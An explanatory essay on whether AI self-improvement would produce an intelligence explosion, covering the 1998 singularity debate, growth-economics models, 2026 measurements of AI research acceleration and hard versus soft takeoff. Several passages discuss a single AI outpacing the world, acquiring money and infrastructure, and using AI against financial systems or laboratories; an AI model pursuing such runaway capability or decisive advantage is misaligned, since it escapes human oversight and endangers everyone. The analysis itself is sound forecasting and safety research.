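Max More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he noted in his comment, and their cognitive scientists have not yet made anybody smarter. An AI that thinks very fast can do little that a large community of humans could not do by dividing up the work, and it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The step to much greater intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. (He also doubted that the rest of the world would change as fast as the machines, which is a separate question.)

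Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, made a similar point about hardware. Suppose programmers can now imitate a small insect's intelligence and will have a million times more memory and speed in forty years. Without better designs, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Slow humans would have to find those designs, or computers would have to evolve them by trial and error. Evolution would be too slow for a spaceship's control system, where each trial takes a long time, and too risky for a nuclear power plant.

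Yudkowsky called More's objection the best that anyone had raised, and wrote *Singularity Analysis* partly to answer it. He described a loop in which a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. If each round adds less than the last, the AI can stop improving. He expected this to happen before the AI understood its own architecture, while it could only tune the abilities it had. Once it understood the architecture, it could design new ones. He therefore predicted a long delay below human level, then "a sharp snap upwards" that would quickly take the AI past that level.

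Yudkowsky granted that More could be right, since all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might indicate an obstacle that stops any mind at about that level. But he replied that people do not wire their own brains. A far less intelligent process, set up by their genes, does it, so we can learn little from human experience about a mind that can rewrite itself. Even if an AI did get stuck at the human level, he thought it would stay there for at most ten years. His reply removes More's evidence but provides none for the opposite view, and he himself called the page a series of educated guesses.

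In his reply to More, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity never came. The analyst might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so if hardware doubled every two years, software would improve at a steady rate, and large projects that tried to do better would fail. Vinge said he was not claiming this was true, and admitted that he had not defined effectiveness.

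Murphy's Counterpoint alone would not stop growth. In Yudkowsky's illustration, hardware improves at a rate proportional to the researchers' ability. If their ability rises only with the logarithm of hardware speed, it no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but it still grows exponentially. To get a real slowdown, the analyst of 2050 would also need Hanson's point that research gets harder.

Vinge said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on building large systems by conventional engineering. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was more likely, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. Developers have since moved a long way toward such methods, which by Vinge's test makes the Counterpoint less likely. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that developers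 no longer design most abilities one by one, but train a model to predict a very large body of text and then draw out the abilities that emerge.

### From an analogy to a number

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky complained that Vinge's idea was too abstract to check for flaws, and that people needed a specific model whose assumptions they could challenge. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself. He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

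The same reactor shows why delays matter. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came late, from the decay of other atoms, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chips to improve would grow far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software, even if each round brought the same gain.

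Yudkowsky then described three cases for AI:

- In a "fizzle", each round returns less than the AI put into it. If an AI invests an amount of work w and gets back only log(w), reinvesting the gain is nearly useless. With w = 1,000, the first round returns 6.908 and every later one about 6.915.
- In a "combustion", returns stay slightly above the break-even point, as they have in the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up over a period that leaves people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
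- In an "explosion", returns are well above break-even and each round is short. His evidence was that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

Evidence from evolution suggests that large gains in intelligence do not always become exponentially harder. But natural selection is very different from software research, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

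The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats intelligence as the product of software raised to the power α and hardware raised to the power β, and assumes that both improve in proportion to the intelligence invested in them. Growth is then exponential if α and β add up to 1, leads to a singularity if they add up to more, and is slower than exponential if they add up to less.

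Economists use a related equation that takes account of how much harder ideas become. If A is the efficiency of AI software, then, leaving out constants:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (research effort)^λ

λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if they often duplicate one another's work it is lower. β (no longer the hardware exponent) measures how much harder new ideas become as software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, which gives:

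dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

So e equals λ − β. Researchers usually report the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If λ is 0.6, the middle value gives e = 0.1, as in the table's second row, and the full range gives values of e from about −0.9 to 0.4. At the low end, each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last, and at the high end it takes about a quarter less time.

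The range is wide partly because r compares two quantities that are both hard to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured one of them. They trained small language models using the publicly known methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared how much computing power the models needed to do equally well on simple tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times, or 5.5 doublings.

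To calculate r from this, one has to know how much cumulative research effort grew over the same years. If it grew thirtyfold, r was about 1.1, but if it grew a hundredfold, r was about 0.8. A reasonable disagreement over whom to count as a researcher, or how to count experiments, could therefore move the estimate across the critical value. Data accounted for about two thirds of the doublings, so an AI that could improve only model designs would have had the smaller share to work on.

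METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has tried to measure AI's contribution directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a person needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, to cut it by each further 1 per cent, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

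METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. At METR's rate, people would have achieved about 4 per cent for the full $10,000. The best AI was cheaper than people on budgets up to about $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since, so the result is a better guide to the summer of 2026 than to later progress.

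### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

The equation for r assumes that more AI researchers produce more research, but they also need computers to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is well below 1, extra researchers soon stop helping because there are too few chips to run their experiments.

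Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models, which gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, each input was nearly useless without the other.

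The models differ in how they define a useful experiment. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. If ideas that work on small AI models also work on large ones, each software improvement allows more useful experiments without more chips. But if researchers have to test each idea at nearly full scale, and full scale keeps growing, better software does not relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments. Data from four companies over ten years cannot settle which case holds, particularly because people did nearly all the research in those years.

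METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a later paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists. They considered whether an acceleration might fade because of shortages of data, of chips for training or running models, or of experiments, or because gains help only with particular tasks. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, and called their numerical estimates a loose first draft.

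METR also warns that people use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Some use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, which would include Sullivan's chip designers. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement in the weak sense while e is still below 0.

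### What a ceiling changes

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail somewhere. The simplest correction adds a ceiling, K, as in an S-curve:

dA/dt = kA² × (1 − A/K)

Suppose that the ceiling is a million times the starting speed, which is a little less than Forethought's estimate of the room left for conventional computing. The time needed to reach half the ceiling is:

4 years × [1 + (ln(K/A₀) − 2) / (K/A₀)]

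The second term in the bracket is about 12 millionths, so the computers reach half the ceiling 25 minutes after the original equation reaches infinity. If the ceiling is only a thousand times the starting speed, they reach half of it about a week after that date. A distant limit therefore prevents infinite speed but hardly changes how soon the computers become very fast.

A minimum doubling time makes more difference than a limit on computation. In the equation, the nineteenth doubling takes four minutes, which is far too short if it involves making new chips. If no doubling can take less than a month, a millionfold increase takes just over five years, and if none can take less than six months, it takes twelve. Proving that computation has a limit therefore does little to show that a singularity would be slow. Delays in each round of improvement matter much more, and so does anything that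 pushes e below 0.

### The evidence of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measure it had long used internally. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of the company's own code. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

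In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

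An explosion of the kind Yudkowsky described would begin with a change like this, but so would several other things. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The slow years before 2026 also make the change look larger than it was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the release, points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and to models that reason step by step. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain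 came from reinforcement learning. Part of the bend in 2026 may therefore reflect only OpenAI's return to a neglected stage of training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Broader measures of capability have not shown the same bend. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, so a model that predicts better may not immediately score higher on tests.

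Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. An earlier acceleration came from developers introducing reasoning models and using reinforcement learning more heavily, which did not require AI to do any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of its four measures rose faster after these changes, while the fourth followed a single straight line throughout.

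AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up progress much. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, research would go at most 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher can do. That is a large gain but well short of eightfold, and the gain for the laboratory as a whole may differ.

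*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the sceptical case using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but real research is messier. The paper finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied.

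METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study but also the hardest to check, because Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the one capability chart METR could publish and suggested that it fits a single large jump when the Mythos model appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

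Hanson drew this distinction between a one-time gain and a faster rate of growth in 1998, and a few data points cannot reliably separate the two. Nor can anyone work out r from the loss curves, because nobody knows how much research ability a given fall in loss adds. But if e is above 0, the pace would have to rise repeatedly without a matching increase in people and chips, which a burst of investment would not cause. METR's fit to OpenAI's data has only one bend so far. OpenAI thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would add a second bend.

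## Whether the rest of the world would slow it down

If AI research sped itself up and produced a superintelligence within months, that superintelligence would still have to deal with existing factories, laboratories, banks and governments. Max More thought these would prevent a singularity even if he was wrong to doubt rapid self-improvement.

### More's Surge

In his 1998 comment, More rejected the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first greater-than-human intelligence. His reasoning has four steps:

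1. A superintelligence can change the world only by working with people, companies and other machines. For that it needs plenty of money and their cooperation.
2. It has to test its ideas and turn them into physical changes. This takes time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics already exist.
3. The organisations it depends on are slower than it is, but they dominate the economy. It will mostly have to work at their pace, and will speed up the whole only a little.
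4. So even if superintelligence arrives suddenly, its effects on the world will be gradual.

He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change much faster than people are used to but nowhere near vertical.

The first step is true, but the delay may be short. A program that was better than anyone else at writing software or trading shares could quickly raise money and pay people to do physical work. More also thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference. But software is easy to copy, so the number would stay small only while hardware was scarce.

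On the third step, More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. This shows how slowly people adapt to a new tool, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could plan the reorganisation itself and do much of the work. The second step is the hardest to answer, because intelligence does not make concrete set or cells divide much faster.

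Benford expected active resistance as well as delay. He thought any group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind would suffer glitches and failures of power and support. It would also have to protect its supplies from "outraged humanity", so physical power would still depend on dealing with everyone else.

His claim that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity finite holds only for some kinds of resistance. In Yudkowsky's example of computers that redesign themselves, their speed A grows at a rate kA² and becomes infinite after four years. Resistance in proportion to A changes the equation to:

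dA/dt = kA² − cA

If the resistance cancels half the initial growth, A still becomes infinite, after about five and a half years instead of four. If it cancels all the initial growth, A never starts to rise. Once growth is under way, only resistance that increases faster than A² is certain to keep A finite. Political opposition might increase that fast, since a greater threat provokes more of it, but there is no obvious reason why glitches would.

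### Whether one group could run ahead

Sandberg's comment was about whether a small group could get far ahead of everyone else. People who adopt a useful technology early gain an advantage that helps them get the next one early too. But trade, publication and imitation spread technologies to everyone else. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie teddy bear" because few people except the rich had one, but by 1998 it was an ordinary possession. Sandberg thought new technologies were spreading faster than older ones had.

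He also argued that a group has to be large to keep developing on its own. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists in more fields, and a small group will not have them all. He guessed that the smallest group able to continue indefinitely is between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

That guess assumes that the specialists are people. A company with one sufficiently capable AI could run thousands of copies, each studying a different field. The minimum size would then depend on physical production, which is still a serious obstacle. Making an advanced chip, for example, takes machines and materials from suppliers in several countries.

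Some participants expected superintelligence or nanotechnology to give its first owner unlimited power. Sandberg thought this unlikely because several conditions would have to hold at once. The new technology would have to overcome every other technology used against it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would need a long enough lead to prevent anyone from building a rival, the ability to detect attempts to build one, and the will to act even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. The United States had the first nuclear weapons but could not control their development elsewhere. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge among competing groups with early prototypes of their own.

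Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison because a bomb does not help its owner find rival projects or design a better bomb. The size of a lead also depends on how fast abilities grow. If rivals are a year behind, a leader whose abilities double every year is twice as capable as they are, while one whose abilities double every month is about four thousand times as capable.

Vinge expected adoption to be fast. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted "throw-away" infrastructure that would be so much better and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in older systems would have to switch. If he was right, it would be hard for anyone to keep a technology to themselves, but the slow organisations More described would also not hold back change for long.

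### Fast hands

More had allowed for an exception if nanotechnology and robotics came before superintelligence. His critics replied that these technologies could come soon after it. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would leap far enough past the human level to create "rapid infrastructure", mainly through nanotechnology. Vinge, answering Benford, thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

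Building the first assembler with existing tools would take experiments, and neither writer estimated how many a superintelligence would need. It might need far fewer than human researchers, because it could choose experiments better and simulate more of the chemistry. Bostrom thought that superintelligence without nanotechnology might still change important features of the world in a very short time, but that it would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

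Ordinary robots would do physical work more slowly than nanomachines. Binder calculated that an economy run entirely by robots and AI could double about once a year. This is much slower than the month or two Vinge had imagined, but at that rate the economy would be about a thousand times larger in ten years.

### Hanson's slow and fast modes

On 14 September 1998 Hanson asked the singularity's advocates what would make growth so much faster than in recent experience. He had already set out what such a change would require in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), which describes growth as the result of a market for investment.

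This market matches savers with the projects that technology makes possible. People would rather have things now than later, so they save only if they expect a return. Hanson put the typical rate of impatience at about 3 per cent a year. Savers want a higher return if they expect to be richer in future, because extra money will then matter less to them. Hanson ranked the projects from best to worst, and people fund them in that order until the next one would pay less than savers demand.

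The economy can then grow in two ways. In the familiar slow mode, better technology makes more projects worth funding, so people put a larger share of their capital into producing more capital. The rate of return hardly changes, because it depends mostly on how impatient people are. In the fast mode, saving is already close to its maximum, so better technology raises the rate of return instead, and growth can become very fast.

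To push the economy into the fast mode, a technology has to improve even the worst project anyone funds, so it has to be useful almost everywhere. An invention that makes a few projects hugely profitable may not affect growth at all, because competitors foresee the profits and race to be first. They start each project as soon as it is barely profitable, and the race uses up the extra gain.

Bottlenecks limit the effect of even a large improvement in one technology. If generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would save little at first, because in Hanson's account most of the price of electricity covers transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, without a similar fall in the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular business.

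Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet this condition soon, but thought that all new technologies together might. His measure of saving rose from 34 per cent in 1825 to 68 per cent in 1995, and at that pace would approach 100 per cent around 2150. Bostrom objected that this trend rested on three data points and a fourth that Hanson called very crude. He added that people may have saved more because they were less likely to lose their savings to a monarch or die of plague before using them. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was especially problematic.

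Bostrom also suggested that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be broad enough. Hanson accepted that both might have very wide uses but doubted that early breakthroughs in either would quickly lead to advanced ones.

### Jumps in the past

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to the Extropians list on 5 June, Hanson (1998) gave a much earlier date than 2150. If history was a guide, the economy might switch to a faster mode within about 50 years and then double in one month to four years. His second method ignored saving and looked for a pattern in two million years of economic history.

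Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found three periods of roughly steady growth. In the 2000 revision, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and industry itself every 6.3 years. The world economy as a whole was doubling only about every 15 years because the change from farming to industry was still under way. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

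Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over so long a span, but scholars have only rough estimates of how many people lived in 5000 BC and what they produced. The model's dates for the jumps are even less reliable. When Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data from before 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry but put the transition to industry forty years later than the full data did. One of his methods for dating the next jump gave 1976 and 1996, both of which had already passed.

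Hanson returned to the subject in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he predicted a doubling time of between a week and a month. He based this on past accelerations of 60 to 250 times. Those accelerations would shorten the present doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months, so his figure fits only if the calculation starts from the shorter doubling time of industry itself. He said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the article's opening was bolder than his last draft, which had said only that such a change "may" come.

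By then he had identified a technology that could pass his own test: a machine that could replace human workers. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect almost everything. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 per cent of American output. He expected machines that could replace workers to speed up growth, even if they were no more intelligent than people, for three reasons. Factories can make a machine much faster than parents and schools can raise a worker, the cost of computing falls quickly, and wider use of computers would lead to more innovation in them.

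### Weak links

Economists now study More's objection by dividing the economy into tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) assumes that the economy needs many kinds of task and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

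In one example, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation approaches 100 per cent, but growth settles at 2 per cent a year, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. In another, machines take over every task in research, and output becomes infinite in finite time. In a third, growth explodes without complete automation.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by:

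(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula holds when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. When σ is one half, the economy resembles a job done in stages. If a job takes one hour of thinking and two of building, instant thinking cuts it from three hours to two, so people finish 1.5 times as many jobs. The table gives the multiplier for three shares of the economy.

| Elasticity (σ) | Software, 2% of costs | Cognitive work, 33% | Nearly everything, 95% |
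|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by only 19 per cent. At 0.75, output would more than triple. Both results assume that people whose work is automated stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks, as Binder assumes, output would rise further.

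Some historical evidence supports a low elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Over the same half-century, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

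Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread through both production and research. They ran the model with two sets of assumptions:

- If machines keep improving at tasks as they have in American business generally, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.
- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

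The first result is close to More's Surge and the second to a slow singularity. The model cannot show which is more likely, because the difference comes from the assumed rate of improvement. The historical rates are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum by which machines must have improved faster than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

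### The case for explosive growth

Opponents of the weak-link view mostly accept the mathematics but expect the bottlenecks to ease sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast. An AI workforce could expand much faster than a human population, and the larger economy would support more research, raising growth again. A quick wave of automation would add another jump in output. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but they also think nobody should be highly confident of it.

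Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the dispute to whether machines will eventually be able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that they can never do at least one essential physical task, so human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes instead that data from each task eventually help to automate others. Growth then becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. At first, though, only a few sectors grow rapidly while the wider economy still depends mainly on labour, so slow early growth in the wider economy would not show which assumption is right.

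*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Within AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that growth slows if the set of tasks only humans can do shrinks too slowly. On More's point about waiting for results, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that there is no direct evidence of how far time-consuming processes could hold research back.

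Forecasts based on these views differ widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by a total of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53 per cent because he thinks AI will struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to assume.

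Weak links delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers, so More's argument is a better reason to expect slow growth than slow harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if the economy is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to a single link can be very costly. Someone who used a powerful AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

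### Mathematics and output per hour in 2026

More made a further exception for "purely ratiocinative advances", meaning those that take only reasoning, which he thought might be less constrained than physical and organisational ones. Mathematics is the clearest example, since a proof needs no factory, customer or permit.

The Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

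American productivity showed no such leap. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published the same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

More would have predicted this, but it is a weak test of his view. The productivity figure covers the year to the third quarter, which ended before the proof appeared, and a theorem in number theory adds almost nothing to output. More was also writing about superintelligence, which today's AI is not. Slow growth in 2026 fits Acemoglu's forecast, but it also fits *Data-Driven Automation*, in which a few fields speed up long before the rest.

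Experimental science is a better test, because it combines reasoning with physical work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

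These are scientists' own impressions, but they fit More's point that even a very fast thinker has to wait for the results of experiments. Robots might shorten part of the wait by running many experiments at once and working through the night, which would clear a backlog caused by a shortage of staff. They could do much less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

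## Hard and soft take-off since 1998

If AI speeds up research but trials and construction take as long as before, a singularity could be sudden inside a laboratory and gradual everywhere else. Whether that would be a hard or a soft take-off depends on the definition. Since Vinge used the terms in 1998, other writers have changed both how long each kind is supposed to last and which process they time.

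### Vinge's terms and his bet

The earliest documented use of "soft take-off" is in Hanson's comment for the 1998 symposium, written before the open debate began on 6 September. Hanson quoted Vinge on a soft take-off that would take "about a century", though Vinge expected a much faster transition.

The idea of a very quick transition was already familiar on the Extropians list, though under other names. In October 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that the last stage could take considerably less than two weeks if protein-making machines were connected to the Web. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) describes a similar forecast by Dan Clemmensen, in which people and machines linked by the Internet form a superintelligence that rewrites itself within weeks. Broderick also recounts a February 1995 lecture in which Vinge asked what people would build five months after the first human-level machine,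 and what the machine would build five months after that.

When Vinge made his bet in September 1998, he ranked particular scenarios, calling it "really foolish" to bet and giving the time of his guess to the second. From most to least likely, Vinge listed:

1. a very hard take-off through "fine-grained distribution", in which the mind emerges from vast numbers of small networked processors
2. no singularity, because of software complexity
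3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines together become a superhuman entity

The two extremes are an abrupt take-off and none at all. Which one happens depends on whether anyone finds a way to build very large software systems, since the hardware would already be in place. Vinge thought Metaman would probably be a very gentle take-off. Amplification might develop slowly and then explosively, and it could "sneak up on us" from research that seemed irrelevant to the public.

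Vinge did not want the outcome he thought most likely, and hoped instead for a soft take-off, the safer kind. In his replies to the symposium, he mentioned an outcome Moravec had imagined, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else.

Vinge gave his reasons in a 2005 talk. By then he defined a soft take-off as one that takes years, perhaps with a disputed beginning and end. A hard take-off might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Nobody could plan for it, because it would be more like an earthquake than a social change. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or even as a marketing success. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that most of his friends thought such a fast change terribly unlikely. He found it frightening, but less implausible than they did.

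In March 2008 the blog post *Better word than "singularity"* proposed calling the whole event "the takeoff", because people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs.

### One machine or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun their best-known disagreement on the Extropians list. On 11 September 1998 Hanson argued that progress in AI seemed to need many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's analysis, which relied on "a few big wins". Another member, John Clark, asked what would happen if the small insights started coming astronomically faster. As Finney and colleagues record, Hanson answered that he would first need to hear why that would happen.

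Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and debated it in person in 2011. They called the event "foom". Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in capability. It would take weeks or hours instead of years or decades, and would make one AI far more capable than anything else in existence. That AI would quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

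Hanson accepted much of the first part, since his own forecast that year had the world economy doubling within weeks. He rejected the second part because he expected the gains to come from many firms that buy, sell and copy one another's improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together and no single project would leave the rest behind.

In a local take-off, a project that starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's ability to innovate would have to double that ability about thirteen times to match everyone else. It would also have to keep nearly all its improvements to itself, because otherwise its rivals would double too. Yudkowsky thought this could happen because an AI that rewrites itself would have little use for outsiders' discoveries. Hanson pointed out that few firms in history had kept even a modest lead for long.

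LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists two of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. One is an overhang, meaning available resources that nobody can yet use well. If the missing piece is software, whoever finds it can immediately run it on all existing computers. The other is that small genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees produced an enormous difference in ability. Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* says that takeoff could instead be slow if the software needs more computing power than anyone has, or has to learn from real-world events that happen at their normal pace.

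Yudkowsky also argued that a gradual take-off was unlikely. He expected that when an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, the process would either fizzle out or explode. Take-off would be gradual only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

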